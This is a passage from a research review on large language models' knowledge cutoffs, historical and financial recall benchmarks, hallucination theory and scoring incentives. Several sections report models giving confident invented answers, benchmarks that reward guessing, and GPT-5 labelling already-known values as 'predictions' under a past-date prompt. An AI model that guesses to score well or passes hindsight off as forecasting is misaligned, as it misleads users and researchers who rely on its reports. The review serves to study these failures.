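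Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2% on the Polish exam, while students averaged 44.1%. The exam is in Polish, includes open-ended questions, and is about half Polish history. At least for the best models of early 2026, accuracy doesn't necessarily fall sharply on open-ended questions in a language other than English.

The exam is a weak test of recall, though, because every task except the essay supplies a text, map, photograph or other source from which models can take some of the answers. The papers and official answers are also online, so models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues point out that scores differed only modestly between the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers, although the oldest had been public the longest. This is limited evidence against memorization by the 2026 models, because all three papers were public before those models came out.

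The essays may also inflate the overall scores. The models wrote on all three topics, so essays account for 45 of their 90 available points, compared with 15 of 60 for students. Seven of the eight models got close to full marks on the essays. Essays that argued for the wrong side scored almost the same as those that took the required position, averaging 14.68 out of 15 compared with 14.69.

On the short questions, the models were nearly perfect on antiquity and differed most on the twentieth century, especially communist Poland. Models also scored higher on earlier periods in HiST-LLM, but the cause is probably different for this exam. Many of its difficult modern questions require knowledge specific to Poland, while its questions on antiquity cover material taught in many countries.

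Specialist questions remain difficult for newer models. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the Chinese imperial examination system, which lasted more than 1,300 years. Even the best models struggled with complex research questions. These questions require weighing evidence as well as recalling facts, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the difficulty. The knowledge scores from Chronologic, which tests how well models answer from the standpoint of a past date, have a similar limitation because some of the questions require models to make inferences or decline to answer.

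There seem to be no HiST-LLM results for newer models, which would be more informative. Stanford AIMS Lab lists only the original seven models, though Complexity Science Hub reported a plan to test newer ones such as OpenAI's o3. In June 2026, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically evaluated reasoning models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on historical tasks. *TiEBe* stops at GPT-4.1, and HistoryBankQA and the tests by Kim and colleagues stop at GPT-4o. There is therefore no good measurement, by era and region, of what the models on sale in December 2026 can recall without documents.

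## Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's knowledge usually declines over the months before its stated cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. If an event generates 50 web pages in its first month and 500 in its first two years, training text that ends after the first month contains only a tenth as many pages about it. Claude Sonnet 3.5's rising errors on economic figures before its stated cutoff fit this pattern, as does the gradual decline in accuracy on newer medical guidelines.

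### What developers publish

Anthropic distinguishes a model's training data cutoff, when its training text ends, from its "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the latter as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they were months apart for some older models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Willison reported when Haiku 4.5 came out that their reliable cutoffs were January and February 2025, respectively.

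The table shows stated cutoffs for some models released in 2026. The Claude dates come from the Fable 5.1 page and Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the other two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

| Model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 |
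| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 |

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which provides another source of dates. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends this requirement to every stage of training. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company collected some data as late as July 2026, the month of the model's release and two months after its reliable cutoff. Anthropic's web crawler was still gathering pages that month. Even so, the model may recall little of July's news, because few pages about it existed when the data was collected.

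Many of these summaries are missing. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none.

### Finding the best-fitting date

The cutoff date a developer gives describes what went into the training text, not what the model learned from it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) devised a way to measure what a model learned from a particular source, such as Wikipedia, by comparing how well the model predicts versions of the same pages from different dates.

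Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token 1/5, the perplexity is 5. The method has four steps:

1. Collect about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, in the version that was online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
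2. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that spent one month as a redirect.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that they run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the measured cutoff for Wikipedia.

For example, suppose a country's page named one president until 2020 and another afterwards. A model trained mostly on older copies will predict the first name better, so its perplexity will be lower on the older versions. One page is weak evidence, but thousands can show which date the model fits best. The low point in perplexity is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a spread of dates.

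The method found the expected date for three models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text. They best fit Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, when the Pile's makers copied it. RedPajama, another open model, best fit versions from mid-2019, although its training text included a full copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found two causes for such mismatches. One is failed deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly. C4, a widely used web collection, contained two copies of one page that differed only in spaces and line breaks. RefinedWeb, another collection, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site but still contained many copies from other sites.

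The other cause is that new web crawls contain old pages. A 2023 crawl includes many Wikipedia texts from as far back as 2016, because other sites copied them and never updated the copies. In RedPajama's training text, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The old versions also tended to appear several times, while each page in the March 2023 copy usually appeared once.

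Better deduplication alone may not make a model more current. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the best fit moved to an earlier date. This happened because the older copies from web crawls now counted for more.

The result was clearer for news articles. The models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles, grouped by month of publication, rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end. Newspaper articles seldom have later versions, so old copies can't outnumber new ones. A model's cutoff can therefore differ between sources, and its knowledge of facts that people keep updating may be older than its knowledge of the news.

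### Asking about dated events

The perplexity method requires the probability of every token, so outsiders can use it only on models whose token probabilities are available. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models about events in the news, which works with any chatbot. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand. They kept questions whose answers nobody could have worked out in advance, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected predictable ones, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

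The models had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer as 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores matched those of two human markers closely. To find the cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to divide them into periods with different averages. PELT looks for the division with the lowest total cost:

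total cost = misfit within the periods + penalty × number of breaks.

An extra break reduces the misfit but adds a penalty, so PELT places one only when the average changes substantially. The table compares the breaks with the stated and self-reported cutoffs for some of the models.

| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
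| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

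GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has three quite different dates. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at the September 2023 break, but its refusal rate rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it tried to answer about 68% of the later questions. Given its average of 0.19, it can have earned credit on at most 19% of those questions, so it gave answers that earned no credit to nearly half of them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95.1% of the questions after its last break.

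The measured cutoff also depends on how well a model learns. Meta states the same cutoff for both Llama 3.1 models in the table, but the larger one did well for about six months longer. Smaller models need more repetition to learn a fact, so their recall of recent events probably drops off at an earlier date. A measured cutoff therefore partly reflects recall and shouldn't be taken as the date the training text ended.

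Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two breaks may have gone through separate stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, which could mean that Anthropic trained it mostly on text from before 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. But at least 11 models from nine developers have a break in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine developers ended a training stage then. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text the developers have in common, is a simpler explanation.

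PELT also represents every decline as a series of steps, so it would divide a year of steady decline in a model's scores into a few flat periods. Grok 4's two breaks, about six weeks apart, may be a single gradual decline. The last break is the most informative for users because it usually marks where scores fall close to zero.

Some scores after the break come from luck or marking errors. For example, one question asked which of two tennis players won a semi-final, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. These scores rarely hide the drop, and one model got full marks on only 20 of the 252 questions dated after its cutoff. Cutoffs measured on news events may not apply to other subjects, such as the financial facts in FinDendro, for which Qian and colleagues measured separate boundaries.

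### Knowledge after the stated cutoff

A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

In one test, researchers asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then added a system prompt (a standing instruction that users normally don't see) giving the model's knowledge cutoff as November 2023, and GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the model's original stated cutoff.

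The correct date suggests that the model knew about the meeting but doesn't prove it. Newspapers had reported in October that the White House was planning a meeting in San Francisco in November, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the day. But the same model refused under one system prompt and gave the correct date under another, so a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. Pęzik and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o and found that it refused 99% of questions about events after October 2023. It may have known the answers to some of them. Researchers could check by repeating the questions from November and December 2023 with the altered system prompt, because dozens of unpredictable events would be much harder to guess than a single meeting.

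A model's weights can contain facts from after its main training text was collected, because developers keep gathering data, such as examples of good answers, for the final stages of training. A chatbot can also get later facts from its system prompt, without any change to its weights. Paleka and colleagues cite a system prompt for Claude that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Willison (2026) quotes a newer prompt that describes the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 and identifies that notice as Claude's only source of information about it.

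A model's release date is a safer upper limit than its stated cutoff for what its weights can contain, provided that the developer doesn't change the weights afterwards. Researchers who need events that a model can't have been trained on should use ones from after its release, or at least leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

### The year that a model treats as the present

Self-reported cutoffs were often the furthest from the measured ones. An August 2026 study by van Adrichem and colleagues, which estimated the year a model treats as the present, suggests why. They asked the model directly, using ten prompts. They also gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2015 there", and compared the probabilities of the past tense ("was", "were") with those of the present and future ("is", "are", "will"). They repeated this comparison for every year from 1950 to 2050 and took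 the model's present to be the first year for which the past tense was less likely.

The two estimates come from different stages of training. The tense-based year forms during the main stage, as the model learns which verbs follow which years. Across 13 models that had been through only that stage, it was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text. The directly stated year is erratic at this stage. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

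Van Adrichem and colleagues then added 200 years to every year in the example conversations and repeated the fine-tuning, after which the model gave the current year as 2223. The year that a chatbot states can therefore depend on its fine-tuning examples rather than on where its knowledge ends. Self-reported cutoffs may arise in the same way. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Later models may have learned this date from the many ChatGPT conversations that people posted online.

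The tense test can also be compared with the other two methods. Here are four dates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | December 2023 |
| Verb tense, using months as well as years | April 2023 |
| Questions about news events | March 2023 |
| Best-fitting version of Wikipedia | May 2019 |

The news test used the chat version of the model, and the other two tests used the version without fine-tuning. All three dates can be right because they measure different things. The Wikipedia date shows which version of an often-edited page the model reproduces best, and the news date shows where its recall of events drops. The tense test is quick but sometimes fails badly. With months included, it gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, whose training text ended in December 2023.

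Developers often put the current date in the system prompt. This changes the year a model states much more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B to use such prompts and tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its tenses matched only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the newer models they tested. It stated the right year every time, and the year implied by its tenses matched 53.3% of the time.

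### "Now", "latest" and "ten years ago"

A question such as "Who was Britain's prime minister ten years ago?" has an anchor year, but the model has to work it out:

anchor year = current year − 10.

If a user asks in December 2026 who was British prime minister ten years ago, the correct answer is Theresa May. A model that treats 2024 as the present will count back to 2014 instead of 2016 and correctly recall that year's prime minister, David Cameron. Including the current date in the system prompt should prevent this error if the model uses it, and so should naming the year in the question.

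Neither remedy is enough for questions containing "now" or "latest". If a model's knowledge ends in early 2026, giving it today's date won't supply the winner of an election held that November. At best, the model can give the most recent answer in its training text and warn that it may be out of date. It may instead give an older answer. LLaMA2's answers best matched 2019, although its training text ran to 2022.

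The tense results suggest that a model might correctly repeat that the year is 2026 and still describe something planned for 2025 as if it were in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested single verbs rather than full answers, so their results don't show how often this happens in conversation.

Many questions about the present don't mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, in effect, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers requires action. The model relied on older US standards with higher thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff, or indicate that its information might be old.

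### New facts about old periods

The cutoff also affects questions about the distant past, because knowledge of it keeps changing. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking what Sir Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 British census. He appeared to be holding a séance. The census records were closed for a century, until January 2022, so a model whose training text ended in 2021 couldn't have learned this, however thoroughly that text covered the 1920s.

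Research can change an answer in the same way. Richard III died in 1485, but archaeologists found his remains only in 2012, under a car park in Leicester. A model trained on earlier text could not give their location.

Figures for past years change too, since agencies revise their statistics and companies sometimes restate their accounts. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now contain only the corrected numbers. A model trained on text from 2001 would give the original earnings, while a model trained on later text could give either version.

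A model may repeat an outdated figure even if its training cutoff falls after the correction, because a figure that stood for 20 years may appear on far more pages than its replacement. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff could still give the old growth rate for 1975 several years after a statistical agency revised it. Anyone who needs the latest estimate for an old year has to check when the agency last revised it, because the model's cutoff doesn't provide that date.

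## Why models invent answers, and whether they know what they know

When a model has never learned a date, it can say so, but it often gives a date anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. They argue that the main stage of training leaves gaps that a model fills by guessing, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward the guesses.

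### The floor under a base model's errors

A base model, which has finished the main stage of training but has not been fine-tuned, continues text the way its training text usually continues. In that text, a date almost always follows "was born on", so the model produces a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimator devised by Alan Turing uses this share to predict that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. For those people the model can only guess among 365 dates, so it will nearly always be wrong. Its overall error rate on birthday questions should therefore be at least about 20%.

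Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate and prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training statements and m is the number of wrong answers for each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things appear in the training text. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the floor is about 8% for a million statements and about 19% for a billion.

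The proof uses the model as a judge. Mix equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (a small term) − δ.

A model has no basis for judging statements about birthdays it never saw, so it misclassifies about half of them. If these statements make up 20% of the total, the misclassification rate is at least 10%, and doubling that gives the same 20% minimum as before. The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text does, which should raise the error rate further.

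Dated facts create many such gaps, because a quantity such as a company's revenue is a separate fact for every year. But the theorem assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, which is a poor assumption for unemployment in successive quarters. It applies better to the opening date of a small factory or the day of an obscure meeting.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Book and article titles usually appear in several places, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

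### Why guessing survives later training

Developers fine-tune the base model partly to reduce invented answers, then compare versions using standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

Counting only correct answers can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini attempted almost every question and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

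The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a tester wants a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a right answer should earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). For a model whose chance of being right is p,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Take a model that is 30% sure a factory opened in 1962:

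| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering "1962" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.30 |
| 25% | 0.33 | +0.07 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 |

The 25% row is the usual negative marking for four-option questions, under which a model that is 30% sure should still answer. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

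Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. They tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), using SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025. One of the questions asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

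They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table, calculated from their scores, shows the percentage of questions each model got right and wrong with no penalty stated in the question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
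| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how they would be marked, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

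The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections and replies

The mathematical claim depends on its assumptions. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper's basic bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of the facts. It also distinguishes the claim that calibrated models must sometimes hallucinate from the stronger claim that they do so at a particular rate. The 2025 theorem avoids the vacuous bound because its correction for the amount of text shrinks as the text grows, but it requires the assumption that answers follow no pattern.

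The theorem applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't prove that invented answers are inevitable. A program that answered questions from a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to all others, would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise points out that chatbots can abstain when uncertain. Fine-tuning can also change a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4 in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the fine-tuned version was less so.

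The evidence about incentives is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that judging models by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad, but it doesn't show that developers have turned down safeguards for that reason. Changing the marking may matter less than the o4-mini example implies, since *Check The Scoreboard* found that negative marking left the ranking of 31 models much the same. Human preferences are another possible cause of invented answers. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research in which training on people's ratings amplified overconfident language, although Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which the same kind of training reduced invented answers.

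Invented answers may also come from a fault inside the model. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes research by Anthropic on a model with an internal circuit that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off, so the model may invent an answer when the name is familiar but it doesn't have the answer. A question about a famous company's revenue in 1985 seems likely to cause this, because the name is familiar and the figure may not be. That would fit the finding by Shah and colleagues that models gave more wrong figures and more right ones for larger companies. This explanation is compatible with the one about incentives, since poor incentives could be why training doesn't correct the fault.

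Kalai and colleagues concede that their marking scheme is crude. It treats a date that is wrong by a day the same as one that is wrong by a century, and it doesn't account for cautious answers such as "probably the early 1960s". Users also rarely state how confident they want a model to be. Search helps only when it finds the answer, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when it doesn't.

### Comparing answers with claims to know

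The penalty rule works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. Qian and colleagues tested this ability on dated facts with FinDendro, released in October 2026. They sampled 2,226 US facts from January 1999 to September 2026: 1,353 monthly values of economic and market series, 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. The right answer is always the value published at the time. Two reviewers checked 50 of the facts, along with their questions, and found no errors.

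Each fact appears in four separate prompts. One fact is US consumer price inflation in June 2023, with the options 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The right answer is 3.0%.

1. The value prompt asks what inflation was and offers the four values.
2. The recall prompt offers each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a best guess by a model that doesn't know. That makes eight options.
3. The prediction prompt asks the model to predict inflation in June 2023. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction.
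4. The dated prompt repeats the prediction prompt but tells the model to assume that it is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

Qian and colleagues took two precautions against lucky answers. First, they excluded from the accuracy score every numerical fact that a model could get right by choosing the option nearest to the previous month's value. The June 2023 question stayed in because inflation in May was 4.0%, and the nearest option, 3.4%, is wrong. Second, they used balanced accuracy for the Federal Reserve's decisions because it left rates unchanged in 78% of the months. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

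In the table, accuracy comes from the value prompt and claims come from the recall prompt. The second column covers the controlled facts and the third covers the full sample.

| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right on facts it claimed to know | Right on facts it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
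| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

### False confidence and false ignorance

The two small Qwen models were falsely confident. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was not far above chance and, after correction for guessing, corresponds to knowing about 12% to 14% of the controlled facts. When either model claimed to know a fact, it was right only about 40% of the time, so the claim was very weak evidence of knowledge.

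GPT-5 made the opposite error. It answered that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, but picked the right value, $55.51, as its guess. It did the same for Chevron's price in January 2006 and for the average yen exchange rate in February 2024.

Comparing GPT-5's 76% with its 38% somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the two figures cover different sets of facts and the full sample includes many from after the model's training text ended. The results for controlled facts up to the third quarter of 2024, where its financial knowledge ended, are more informative. GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of these facts and got 75% of those it disclaimed right. It disclaimed all the later facts and got 33% right. If it can get 33% right by estimating, the correction for guessing implies that it had stored the answers to about 63% of the earlier facts it disclaimed.

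Whether this counts as a failure depends on what "know" means. The recall prompt doesn't state how sure a model must be before claiming to know a value. If the standard is 90% confidence, a model that is 75% sure should disclaim knowledge of the value and offer its best guess. GPT-5's claims were right 95% of the time, so its behaviour is close to what a strict penalty for wrong claims would encourage. GPT-5 also only had to recognise $55.51 among four prices. Someone who wants a reliable figure loses some useful answers to GPT-5's caution, but its disclaimers seriously mislead a researcher who needs facts that the model has never learned.

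DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in both ways. It was wrong on 35% of the facts it claimed to know and right on 48% of those it said it did not know. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, its accuracy was only 8 percentage points higher on the facts it claimed to know. The difference was 18 points for GPT-5 and 39 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's claims were the most informative, although it knew less than GPT-5.

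How closely models' claims to know matched their accuracy also depended on the type of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%, and GPT-4o got 33% right but claimed to know none. These were prices of large, well-known companies, so a familiar name doesn't always stop a model from saying "I don't know". Perhaps fine-tuning teaches models to say they don't know exact market prices, whether or not they have stored them. Llama-3.3-70B was overconfident about economic series, claiming to know 53% but getting only 32% right. For Federal Reserve decisions, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four of the larger models.

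### Where knowledge and claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's financial knowledge ended and when it stopped claiming to know things. They put the end of knowledge at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

threshold = 27% + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − 27%).

For a model that scored 87% in 2015–2020, the threshold would be 57%. A model's claims were counted as ending when the share of facts it claimed to know fell below half its 2015–2020 level.

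| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The dates agree well for GPT-5, so a model can stop claiming knowledge at about the right date even though it judges individual facts from before that date poorly.

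Llama-3.3-70B continued to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Its financial knowledge probably ended much earlier than its knowledge of the news. Pęzik and colleagues found that an earlier version, Llama 3.1 70B, answered questions fairly well about news events from as late as 2023.

Some of these estimates depend on the chosen threshold. Lowering it from halfway to a third of the way up from chance moved the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter, and Llama's gap remained six or seven quarters. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so its dates are less certain.

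### Telling the model that it is an earlier date

Researchers often test forecasting on past events by telling a model to assume an earlier date. The table compares the prediction prompt with and without that instruction.

| Model | Claimed to know the outcome | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
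| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

The instruction nearly eliminated claims to know the outcome in three of the four larger models, but it hardly changed the accuracy of any of them. Dropping the claims was reasonable, since nobody on 31 May 2023 could have known June's inflation rate. But a model that lacked later information would also have become less accurate.

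For facts within the period it knew about, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. Its accuracy on later facts was 39%. When told that the date was 31 December 2020, it "predicted" that Intel's January share price would be exactly $55.51. This is hindsight leakage, but because the answers are labelled as predictions, a researcher could easily mistake it for skill at forecasting.

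Period-trained models should not have this problem, but those Qian and colleagues tested were too small to be a useful comparison. Eleven versions, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022, scored between 25% and 30% for periods both before and after their cutoffs.

FinDendro covers only US financial facts, and the researchers ran each prompt once. Its controls remove only the simplest way of estimating an answer, so some right answers may come from extrapolating a trend. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are much less capable than the best models of December 2026, for which there seem to be no FinDendro results.

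### Scores for models of late 2026

Newer measurements cover factual questions in general. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software. Besides accuracy, it reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. It also gives a net score, which in effect adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

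When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

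Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%. The choice of penalty therefore determines which of the two comes out ahead:

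| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

The hallucination rate means little without accuracy, since a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three for accuracy or net score. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and they don't separate questions about particular years from other questions.

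Anthropic's models had shown the same tendency earlier in the year. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

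## Answering as if from a past date

To explain an ulcer as a doctor would have in 1975, a model has to leave out everything people have learned since. Users usually ask a modern model to pretend the year is 1975. The alternative is a period-trained model, whose training text stops at an earlier date. Hindsight leakage, in which later knowledge appears in the answer, affects both kinds of model and is hard to measure in either.

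### Telling a modern model to forget

One very strict prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year. It forbids any use of later information and requires the model to assume it never learned that information, even if it seems obvious.

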